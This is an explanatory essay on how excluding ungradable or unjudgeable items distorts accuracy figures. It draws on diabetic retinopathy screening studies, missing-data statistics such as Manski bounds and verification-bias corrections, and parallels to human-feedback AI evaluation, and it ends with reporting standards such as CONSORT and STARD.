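Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. In a screening programme, a nurse or technician photographs the retina through the pupil. A grader then looks for signs such as blocked or leaking vessels and rates the eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina (macular edema), have "referable" disease and should see an eye doctor.

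In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), the correct answers were set by human judgment. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each test image, and a majority decided whether the image was clear enough to grade and whether the disease was referable. Even on the images judged clear enough, the specialists often disagreed. In the larger test set, they were unanimous on only 19.6% of the referable cases.

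Sensitivity and specificity describe a program's accuracy. Sensitivity is the percentage of images with referable disease that the program flags, and specificity is the percentage of images without referable disease that it clears.

### The 2016 test

The larger test set was a random sample of 9,963 photographs from American screening sites. Software failed to process 17 of them, and the specialists classed another 1,158 (11.6%) as not fully gradable. That left 8,788 photographs (misprinted as 8,878 in the abstract). In a second set, from three French hospitals, only 3 of the 1,748 images were excluded.

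The paper became famous because, on the gradable American images, the program gave a random image with referable disease a higher score than a random image without it 99.1% of the time.

Gulshan and colleagues had also trained the program to predict whether an image was gradable. This let them run a second analysis on all 9,946 usable files, in which an ungradable image counted as a reason to refer the patient. They ran it at two settings, one chosen to catch more disease and the other to raise fewer false alarms.

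| Setting | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch more disease | Gradable only | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Catch more disease | All | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| Fewer false alarms | Gradable only | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Fewer false alarms | All | 90.7% | 93.8% |

Sensitivity hardly changed, but at the first setting false alarms rose from 66 to 160 per 1,000 images that needed no referral. The extra false alarms were mostly images that the specialists could grade but the program's quality check wrongly flagged. Blurred images aren't among them, because flagging one now counts as correct.

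The effect on a clinic's workload would be even larger. At the setting with fewer false alarms, the program flagged 767 of the 8,788 gradable images, or 8.7%. With the ungradable images included, it flagged 2,310 of 9,946, or 23.2%.

Gulshan and colleagues counted the excluded images, showed them in a flow chart and measured the effect of leaving them out, which is much more than most of the human-feedback papers did. But some summaries of the results don't mention the exclusion. Their paper's summary box gives the accuracy for "validation sets of 9963 images and 1748 images", though they measured the program's accuracy on fewer. Nine years later, a comparison table in a follow-up from Google and its partners again listed the 97.5% and 93.4% next to the full 9,963 images.

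### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested a deep-learning program on stored photographs from the national screening programme, before any Thai clinic used the program on patients. They removed 4,595 of 29,943 images (15.3%) because the regional grader, the program or both had rated them ungradable. On the rest, the program's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 97%, against 74% for the regional graders, but its specificity was slightly lower.

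Unlike the 2016 exclusion, this one removed an image from the program's test whenever the program itself classified it as ungradable. This can raise a program's score if it rejects difficult images. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out ungradable images may have inflated the program's performance. They also had specialists settle a sample of the disputes over gradability, and the specialists agreed with the program 70.9% of the time, so its quality check was at least better than the regional graders' judgment.

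Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then studied the program in use. Over eight months they visited 11 clinics, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. Previously, nurses had emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist, several weeks' worth at a time, and typically waited another week or two for the results. The program was meant to give an answer in under ten minutes. Most nurses felt they could spot retinopathy but not judge its severity.

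*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the eye photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or partly dark. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing rejected pictures, and were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in them.

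The program ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections also caused delays, which no choice of test images would have revealed. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

During the study, the team began having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of sending every such patient to an ophthalmologist (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This helped avoid unnecessary trips, but it also gave specialists back some of the work the program was supposed to take over.

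*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the program's accuracy in a study of 7,651 patients at nine clinics. For disease that threatens sight, the program's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and specificity was about 95% for both. The abstract reports that 31.5% of patients were referred, but it combines retinopathy, macular edema, poor eyesight and ungradable images in that total, so it doesn't show how many people were referred only because of a bad photograph. In their 2022 commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee called several of the program's supposed benefits "implied but unproven", including a more objective way to decide which images are ungradable.

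### Why the program rejected so many

Leaving bad photographs out of the test affected what readers expected of the program but didn't change the program itself. If Gulshan and colleagues had put all 9,946 images in their headline result, the same program would have rejected the same pictures in Thailand.

The program used specialists' opinions about which images were gradable to learn which ones to reject. The published accuracy applies only to images that pass this quality check, so a developer who wants to match it in a clinic has a reason to make the check strict.

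*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a program that had screened over 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Three specialists graded a random sample of images, one from each of 4,537 patients. The program had classed 947 (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, and the specialists classed 596 (13.1%) that way, so the specialists could grade at least 351 of the images the program rejected. Brant, Singh and colleagues say they set the threshold this strictly to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. The program found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674 images, fewer than it rejected.

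The program's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0%, and its specificity was 96.4%. Both figures leave out the images that somebody couldn't grade, and the sample included only images on which the three specialists reached a consensus. The program graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients got a referral anyway.

Patients and equipment account for much of the rest. In the Indian sample, the program rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Older people more often have cataracts, which cloud the lens, and pupils that don't open fully. Cameras in the Thai screening programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022). In a programme described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025), the programme's own software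 classed 12.2% of cases as ungradable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023, while the share with possible retinopathy stayed fairly steady. Changes that large are more likely to come from how people took the pictures than from the patients' eyes.

MIT Technology Review also points to training on high-quality scans. This can only partly explain the problem, at least for the 2016 version. Specialists had checked the quality of 69,598 of its development images and found only 75.1% fully gradable. The developers therefore had many bad photographs, in a proportion close to what the Thai clinics later produced.

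Excluding participants can make ungradable photographs seem less of a problem. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, found that 26.7% of 3,164 images were ungradable. The researchers then removed 232 of the 1,589 participants because eye conditions had prevented good photographs, and reported that 11.7% of the remaining people had no gradable photograph of either eye. If those 232 people are included, the paper's image counts imply that the share was between 21% and 23%.

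### Accepting everything

A program can also accept photographs it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different product from the one in Thailand, at a health centre in India. Specialists couldn't grade 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. The program rejected only four of the 686, so it graded at least 46 eyes that the specialists couldn't.

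People also sometimes grade photographs that a specialist considers ungradable. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers* (2023), a retina specialist classed 105 images as ungradable. A less specialised grader graded 46 of them and rated 34 of those as having no retinopathy. A patient given that result might be reassured even though the photograph showed very little.

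The share of images judged ungradable depends heavily on who grades them. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) reports that this share ranged from 3% to 27% across readers in one American programme.

### Examining the eye again

When a photograph of an eye can't be graded, doctors can usually still find out what is wrong with the eye. Eye drops that widen the pupil often make it possible to get a gradable photograph. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), drops cut the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%. If drops don't work, a doctor can examine the eye directly with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light.

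Researchers can therefore check how many of the excluded patients had disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. If nobody's eyes had changed between screenings, 10.0% to 38.4% had retinopathy at the first one. In the United States, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) covered 799 patients who had a full examination within a year of an ungradable image. Sight-threatening diabetic eye disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients. Statisticians can use such follow-ups to correct accuracy figures for the cases that nobody verified at first.

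*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* (2022) found that participants with an ungradable scan or photograph were older, poorer, in worse health and more often non-White than the other participants. A screening program tested only on gradable images has therefore been tested least on these groups.

Eye grading most resembles human-feedback research in how items are selected. In both fields, judges decide which items get a label, the published accuracy describes those items, and people then use the system on everything. The eye program has one advantage. Gulshan and colleagues used "ungradable" as a training label, so their program could decline to grade a photograph, whereas the reward models of 2017 scored even clips like the ones that judges had marked "can't tell". The rejections in Thailand were a nuisance, but the team could see and count them and change the procedure.

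Some AI outputs can be checked again, as an eye can be after eye drops. A labeler can recheck a long calculation with pencil and paper, and an engineer can write more tests for a program. The parallel is weaker for a research strategy or a plan to reorganise a hospital. A longer look by a better expert may still not settle whether it was any good, so nobody can do for those tasks what the Scottish researchers did for ungradable eyes.

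The share of disease that blurred photographs hide stays roughly the same whether or not a clinic uses the program, so a follow-up of a few hundred patients remains informative for some time. But RLHF can change how often judges are wrong, as it did for Wen's evaluators, so a follow-up on a system's early outputs could be out of date by the end of training.

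## How exclusion changes a measured result

Gulshan and colleagues knew how leaving out the bad photographs changed their results because they also ran the program on those photographs. In most of the other cases, readers have no results from the part that was left out and can only reason about it.

| Case | What the team left out | Stage | Reason | Count | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
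| Simulated robots, 2017 | Penalty for large torques | Task editing | Viewers can't see force | One edit, in an appendix | Human feedback looks closer to the programmed reward |
| Robots and Atari, 2017 | "Can't tell" pairs | Skipping | Unclear clips | None | Unclear; may make human labels look less informative |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Forums too technical for general readers | Task choice | Labelers' knowledge | Only combined with other removals | Unknown for technical posts |
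| InstructGPT, 2022 | Requests beyond labelers' expertise | Skipping | Labelers' knowledge | None | Gain from feedback probably looks larger |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Samples with widely spread ratings | Later filtering | Disagreement | About 10% | Raters look more consistent |
| PRM800K, 2023 | Solutions that labelers gave up on | Skipping | Too slow, or unclear instructions | In the files, but no published total | May lower the step-trained model's score |
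| Debate about stories, 2024 | Questions without a unanimous answer | Task choice | Need for an answer key | Full rule | Debate probably looks better than on disputed questions |
| SWE-bench, 2023 | Code changes that no test can grade | Task choice | Automatic grading | Only combined with other removals | AI looks better at software work as a whole |
| Remote Labor Index, 2025 | 18 of 64 kinds of freelance work | Task choice | Judging, client contact, AI already able, and others | A list, without reasons for each | Mixed: lower without writing, higher without teamwork |
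| Eye photographs, 2016 | 1,158 of 9,963 photographs | Later filtering | Specialists couldn't grade them | Full count | Specificity of 93.4% instead of 84.0% at one setting |

The entries in the last column are judgements, except the one for the eye study. The effects differ in direction, so readers can't assume a published score is too high and mark it down.

Some of these exclusions removed tasks from a test, and others removed them from training. Removing a task from a test, as with the eye program, doesn't change the system, so the effect on the score is easier to calculate. Removing it from training produces a different system, and the effect on the score depends on how well that system does without the missing examples.

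### How a lead can shrink or reverse

Suppose a study compares methods A and B by the percentage of tasks each completes, and leaves out a share m of the tasks. A's lead across all the tasks is

overall lead = (1 − m) × lead on included tasks + m × lead on excluded tasks

The study measures A's lead over B on the included tasks, and it can also report m if somebody counted the excluded tasks. A's lead on the excluded tasks is unknown and could be anywhere from −100 points, if B completes all of them and A completes none, to +100 points, if A completes all of them and B completes none.

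If 30% of the tasks are excluded and method A leads method B by 20 points on the rest, the included tasks contribute 0.7 × 20 = 14 points to A's overall lead. The excluded tasks contribute between −30 and +30, so the overall lead is between −16 and +44. B is the better method only if it leads by more than 14/0.3, or about 47 points, on the excluded tasks, which would be a big change from trailing by 20 on the included ones.

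If the excluded share of tasks, m, is below d/(100 + d), a lead of d points can't reverse, whatever the excluded tasks are like. For a 20-point lead, the limit is about 17%. Smaller leads can reverse with fewer exclusions. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied a leaderboard of six language models on which the gaps between adjacent models ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points. Leaving out 1% of the comparisons could in principle swap the closest pair, and leaving out just over 10% could swap any adjacent pair.

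The ranking is also easier to reverse when the excluded tasks are most of the work. If a study covers only 20% of the tasks, A's 20-point lead on them adds 4 points to the overall difference, and a 5-point lead for B on the rest cancels it. This may well apply to studies of scalable oversight, since the tasks researchers can score may be a small part of what people hope to supervise.

### A thousand tasks

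A single system's success rate has the same problem. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and judges can assess only some of the results.

| Type of task | Total | Judged | Successes among judged | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 570 | 456 (80%) | 30 |
| Hard | 400 | 120 | 48 (40%) | 280 |

The plain average is 504 successes out of 690 judged tasks, or 73.0%. A paper might report it with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That margin assumes the 690 tasks are a random sample of the 1,000, but hard tasks make up 40% of all the tasks and only 17% of the judged ones.

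Weighting each type by its share of all tasks lowers the estimate to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64.0%. This is correct if the system did as well on the unjudged tasks of each type as on the judged ones. But if it succeeded on only 10% of the unjudged hard tasks (28 of 280) and on 80% of the unjudged routine ones (24 of 30), the true rate is (504 + 28 + 24)/1,000 = 55.6%.

These three figures correspond to three classes of missing data. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Donald Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. The textbook excerpt *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the classes that followed from his work.

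Judges failed to assess 5% of the routine tasks and 70% of the hard ones, so the results are not missing completely at random, which would mean that every task had the same chance of going missing. If they were, for example because a computer fault had deleted 310 verdicts, the plain average of 73.0% would be a fair estimate.

The confusingly named "missing at random" is a weaker condition. A task's chance of going missing may depend on something the researchers recorded, such as the type of task, but among tasks of the same type, that chance must not depend on the result. The reweighted figure of 64.0% is valid only if this condition holds.

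Results are missing not at random if their absence depends on the results themselves, even among tasks of the same type. The 55.6% is an example, which could arise because judges give up on long, confused answers that are also likely to be wrong. The bias can go the other way if judges give up on correct solutions that are too advanced for them.

A reader cannot determine from the judged results whether 64.0% or 55.6% is closer to the truth. Andrews and Oster (2017), in *Weighting for External Validity*, make a similar point about experiments that measure treatment effects. Reweighting is a well-known solution when participants differ from the wider population only in characteristics the researchers observed, but participants often also differ in ways nobody observed.

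### Patients who never had the definitive test

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They measure the accuracy of a cheap screening test by comparing it with a definitive test, such as a biopsy. Most people who test negative never have the biopsy, because it is invasive and expensive, so nobody knows how many of them have the disease.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 test positive. All 100 have a biopsy, and 60 are ill. Of the 900 who test negative, 90 have a biopsy, and 9 of those are ill. Among the people who have a biopsy, the test catches 60 of 69 cases, a sensitivity of 87%.

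Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that works as follows:

1. Group people by their screening result.
2. In each group, find the share of biopsied people who are ill.
3. Assume the same share among the others in that group, and recalculate the accuracy for everyone.

In the example, a tenth of the biopsied negatives were ill, so the correction assumes that 90 of all 900 negatives were ill. On that assumption, the test caught 60 of 150 cases, and its sensitivity falls from 87% to 40%. Its specificity rises from 67% to 95% because the original calculation left out most of the healthy people who tested negative.

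The 64.0% in the 1,000-task example comes from the same calculation, using task type instead of the screening result. The correction assumes that 40% of the 280 unjudged hard tasks (112) and 80% of the 30 unjudged routine tasks (24) succeeded. Someone could make the same correction for PRM800K using the difficulty levels of its problems.

Begg and Greenes's method requires results to be missing at random. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a study of three screening tests for prostate cancer, in which 166 of 403 men had a biopsy. The assumption is plausible for one group in the data and very weak for another.

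Seventeen men had at least one positive result but left the study before a biopsy. They didn't know their test results and were similar to the men who stayed, so they probably had cancer at about the same rate. They are like tasks that went unjudged because a labeler's shift ended.

Another 220 men tested negative on all three tests and had no biopsy. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because a computer system had flagged a suspicious area on his scan. The correction therefore had to estimate the cancer rate among the 220 from one man who wasn't chosen at random, so it could return only 0 cancers or 220. The sensitivities barely changed after the correction, which implies that he didn't have significant cancer.

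Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to biopsy a random sample of people who test negative. They also tried multiple imputation, which fills in the missing results several times using a statistical model. They prefer it when there are many tests, though here it needed the same assumption. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives (ill people whom the test missed).

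Medical researchers often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias and the researchers hadn't recognised it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

### Ranges that need no assumption

The economist Charles Manski, in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), instead splits an average into an observed part and a missing part, then calculates it with the missing part at its lowest and highest possible values. This gives the range in which the full average could fall.

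For the 1,000 tasks, the lowest possible success rate is 504/1,000 = 50.4%, if the system failed every unjudged task. The highest is (504 + 310)/1,000 = 81.4%, if it succeeded on all of them. The range is 31 points wide because judges couldn't assess 31% of the tasks. Running ten times as many tasks would shrink the ordinary margin of error from about 3 points to 1, but the range would still be 31 points wide if judges still couldn't assess 31% of them.

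Claude Fable 5's interrupted run on the Remote Labor Index has a bound of this kind, from 14.6% to 23.8%. The range was narrow enough to be useful because only 22 of 240 projects were missing. A similar range for all freelance work on Upwork would be much wider. If the site's 64 categories were equally large, the index's 23 categories would cover 36% of the work. Even if the sample represented those 23 categories perfectly, the current top score of 21.25% would be compatible with AI completing from 8% to 72% of all projects.

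Nobody seriously believes either extreme, and assumptions can narrow the range between them. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The example of 1,000 tasks shows how much each assumption narrows the range.

| Assumption about the unjudged tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% to 81.4% |
| Unjudged routine tasks succeed as often as judged ones | 52.8% to 80.8% |
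| Unjudged tasks succeed no more often than judged ones of the same type | 50.4% to 64.0% |
| Unjudged tasks succeed as often as judged ones of the same type | 64.0% |
| Unjudged tasks succeed as often as all judged tasks | 73.0% |

The third row is probably the best choice if judges mostly give up on poor work, because it narrows the range by more than half without assuming that judged and unjudged tasks are alike. But if judges sometimes give up on excellent work that they can't follow, the true rate could be higher than 64.0%. Manski also shows that no observed data can refute the assumption that results are missing at random, so using it requires a justification based on how the judges worked.

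### When people's decisions determine what anyone can see

Courts face a version of this problem when they consider using a program to help decide who gets bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers can learn whether a defendant fails to return to court only if a judge released them. The judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom, so reweighting by the recorded facts may not fully correct for the missing outcomes.

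A method called contraction relies on some bail judges being more lenient than others. Suppose cases go to judges at random, the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 70. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and detains the 20 with the highest predicted risk of missing their court date. Researchers can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the strict judge's 70, without needing to know what the 10 defendants detained by the lenient judge would have done.

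*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains newer results with the example of a company that makes small loans. If loan officers approved an application that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right. If they refused one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

A company that randomly assigns loan applications to officers with and without AI help can work out exactly how the two groups differ in sorting good borrowers from bad ones. Both groups see the same number of people who would default, on average, so if one group approved 30 of them and the other approved 50, the first must have refused 20 more. For an AI system deciding alone, the same data give only a range, and its width depends on how many applications the officers refused but the AI would have approved.

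That last result also helps when comparing two methods, because methods that give the same answer to an excluded task can't differ in quality on it. In the example with 30% of tasks excluded, suppose A and B give identical answers on two-thirds of the excluded tasks. They can then differ on only 10% of all tasks, so A's overall lead is between 14 − 10 = 4 and 14 + 10 = 24 points, and A is ahead even if B is better on all of that 10%. Researchers can check whether two short answers match without knowing if they are correct, but this is little use for essays, which almost never match.

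Random assignment could also show whether labelers skip at random. Suppose two labelers each get 1,000 randomly chosen outputs. The first has broad knowledge, judges 950 and approves 665. The second judges 700 and approves 560, or 80%. If they apply the same standard, both sets should contain about the same number of good outputs. The second labeler's 300 skipped outputs must then include between 105 and 155 good ones, depending on how many of the first labeler's 50 skipped outputs are good. That is 35% to 52%, far below the 80% among the outputs the second labeler judged, so these skips are not random.

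Whether a released defendant returns to court is a fact, but the broader labeler's verdict is an opinion and may be wrong. No labeler can supply a verdict on outputs that nobody can judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label, which is rarely a reasonable assumption. If every bail judge detains a certain kind of defendant, or every labeler skips a certain kind of request, there are no labeled cases of that kind to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a single answer only by assuming that results are missing at random and that every kind of case has a real chance of a label. Without those assumptions, it gives ranges.

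### When leaving tasks out is harmless

An exclusion does no harm if the claim covers only the tasks that people could judge. A paper can report that method A beats method B by 20 points on questions a non-expert can check in three minutes, and this claim requires no assumption about other questions.

The group of tasks that people can judge can change as AI improves and its mistakes become harder to find, so researchers have to define it carefully. A claim about "judgeable" freelance projects could cover different projects from one year to the next.

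When two methods are compared, the tasks people can judge may differ between them. Suppose A and B both succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and judges can assess all of A's work. B's work is harder to read, so they give up on 30 of its results, including 25 failures. B's measured success rate is then 55/70, or 79%, so it appears to lead by 19 points even though the two methods perform equally well. This could easily happen with real systems, because Wen's evaluators found programs harder to read after RLHF. Researchers can avoid the problem by dropping a task for both methods whenever either result is unjudgeable, but the remaining tasks may then be unusual.

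The other harmless case is a comparison in which A's lead over B is the same on judgeable and unjudgeable tasks, even if the success rates differ. If A beats B 80% to 60% on the judgeable tasks and 40% to 20% on the others, the published rates are too high for both methods, but the 20-point lead is correct.

Comparisons between AI models often do not meet this condition, because models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Which model ranks higher overall therefore depends on how many software engineering tests the index includes.

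Hong and colleagues list the habit of choosing easily graded tasks as one of three reasons why AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than its effect on the economy. The other two are that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark and that benchmarks often measure progress over earlier AI rather than performance against people. Exclusion probably explains only part of the gap.

### Why human feedback is likely to fail the second condition

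A method that learns from human judgments should help most where those judgments are accurate. If judges pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, their labels train the system toward better answers. At 50% the labels contain no information about quality, and below 50% they train it toward worse answers. So when a study compares human feedback with a method that doesn't use it, and includes only tasks people can judge, human feedback probably shows a larger lead than it would on the excluded tasks.

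Excluding tasks is more likely to exaggerate a benefit than to reverse it. In the example with 30% of tasks excluded, if human feedback has no advantage on those tasks, its overall lead is 14 points instead of 20. If it does 10 points worse on them, the lead is still 11.

Two things could make the gain depend less on whether people can judge the task. What a system learns on tasks people can judge may carry over to other tasks, as Hase and colleagues found it did from easy questions to hard ones. If both methods learn from the same judges, as two RLHF training algorithms might, their performance may also drop by a similar amount on hard-to-judge tasks, leaving the difference between them about the same.

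Excluding hard tasks can also make a method look less useful than it is. Debate is supposed to help people with questions they can't judge alone, so testing it only on questions they find easy would underestimate its benefit. But this may apply only when judges lack access to a document, since Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little when judges lacked skill.

To measure the effect directly, researchers would train systems with and without human feedback, then compare the gain on tasks that judges find easy to assess with the gain on tasks they find hard to assess. Both groups of tasks would need to be equally difficult for the system. Otherwise, a smaller gain in one group could simply mean that its tasks were harder to do.

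Jha's study comes fairly close to testing how exclusion changes a result, by comparing different judges. In the MultiPref dataset it uses, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The six models ranked the same with either group's labels because these differences largely cancelled out. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, switching groups would change the ranking 86% of the time.

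This is mild evidence that a comparison can hold when the judges' knowledge changes. But the comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't show how much each had gained from feedback. The 2,885 pairs are also only 28% of the total. Jha expects them to be easier than average, and so calls the 9.2% a floor. The figure could still be lower, because counting every split vote as a tie gives 2.5% across all the pairs.

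Researchers could use an AI judge to fill in missing human labels. The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. If they behave the same way on skipped items, their labels will be closer to those of the crowdworkers, who had the most trouble judging these items.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that used people and AI to label preference data, reports that people without expertise couldn't easily decide some of the pairs. The team split a carefully checked set into objective and potentially controversial preferences, and measured how well each labeling method matched the original human labels in each group. This comparison shows how results can differ between kinds of item, but it counts the human label as correct even where people were likely to have trouble judging.

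The usual check on a reward model may not reveal the damage either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Halving the strength of the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, which is reassuring if only a few labels are bad. But the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer in a pair, which researchers normally report, hardly changed.

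Agreement between judges would give a rough sign of which items were hard to assess, although judges can agree and still be wrong. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

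## What studies should record and report

PRM800K has a field for when OpenAI's labelers gave up on a mathematics solution, so readers can find out how often this happened. Researchers could have recorded most of the other exclusions with as little effort. Medicine has had rules for recording exclusions for about thirty years.

### Flow diagrams in medical trials

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance and usually loses some of them, because people decline to take part, stop their treatment or miss the last appointment. Authors who follow CONSORT, a guideline first published in 1996, count these losses in a flow diagram. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has a 30-item checklist and opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's remark that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

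A companion document, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, lists the counts authors should report: how many people they assessed, assigned to each treatment, treated as planned, followed up and analysed. They should also give reasons for the losses, and "protocol deviation" is too vague to count as one. When results are missing, they should report how many and why for each treatment group, compare the patients with and without results, and check whether the conclusion holds under other assumptions.

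Human-feedback studies need counts by group too, because judges may give up more often on one method's outputs than on another's.

CONSORT requires the first number in the diagram, the number of people assessed for the trial, only if it is available, and often it isn't. Leaving it out does little harm to the comparison between treatments, because they are assigned at random. The number matters only for judging how far the result applies to other patients. In human-feedback research, the main doubt is usually how far the result applies to other tasks, so the number of tasks a study started with deserves more weight than CONSORT gives to the number of people assessed.

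### Unclear results in medical tests

STARD is a similar guideline for studies of how accurately a medical test detects a disease. It comes closer to the problem of outputs that nobody can judge, because scans and blood tests sometimes give no clear answer. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), requires authors to explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, and to include a flow diagram.

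STARD lets researchers choose how to handle unclear results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, advises against dropping patients with such results. It recommends reporting positive, unclear and negative results separately, and counting unclear ones as errors when calculating accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and a scan finds it in 80, misses it in 10 and is unclear in 10. The scan's sensitivity is 89% (80/90) if the unclear results are dropped, but 80% (80/100) if they count as misses.

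This calculation needs a second test that shows who has the disease. If researchers have an answer key for AI outputs, they can use the same method by counting each "can't tell" as a wrong verdict. Without a key, they can give only a range.

In *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) compared four ways of imaging the eye for glaucoma. They kept unclear results as a separate category and investigated what had caused them. Most human-feedback studies would still have to add an investigation of causes.

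### Whether the rules changed reporting

Stahl, Tietz and colleagues checked how well authors in two medical journals followed the STARD reporting guideline in 2015 and 2019. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (2022) covers *European Radiology*, which began encouraging authors to use the guideline in 2017. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (2023) covers *Radiology*, which has required a checklist since 2016.

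| Share of studies that reported | *European Radiology* (encouraged) | *Radiology* (required) |
|---|---|---|
| A flow diagram | 21% → 50% | 38% → 96% |
| How they handled unclear results | 17% → 6% | 28% → 22% |
| How they handled missing data | 29% → 25% | 31% → 22% |

Flow diagrams became much more common, especially where the journal required the checklist. Reporting on unclear results did not improve in either journal. The declines could be due to chance, since the numbers of studies were small (in *Radiology*, 11 of 39 and then 6 of 27).

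An editor can see at a glance that a diagram is missing, but has to read the methods section closely to notice that it never mentions unclear scans. Some studies may not mention unclear scans because they had none. Stahl and colleagues left a different item out of their scoring because they couldn't tell whether authors had forgotten it or it didn't apply.

Both problems are easy to fix. Authors can put the number of unclear results in the diagram itself, as *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* recommends for research on root canals and related treatment. They can also write "0" when there were none, so that a blank always means they forgot to report the number.

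The broader evidence also suggests modest gains in reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies covered 1.4 more checklist items on average after the first version of STARD came out in 2003. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They note that this doesn't prove CONSORT was the cause. Careful authors may prefer those journals.

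### Standards for AI evaluations

AI researchers have their own reporting forms. Datasheets for datasets are standard questions that the makers of a dataset answer about how they built it. Data statements describe the people who helped produce a collection of language data, and the Human Evaluation Datasheet records the details of experiments in which people assess generated text.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that filling in forms by hand duplicates work, and note that this kind of documentation has not caught on widely. Their software instead builds a record from what developers and researchers have already published. Across 635 benchmarks, the median record was only 10.7% complete, though the software may have missed some published details. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

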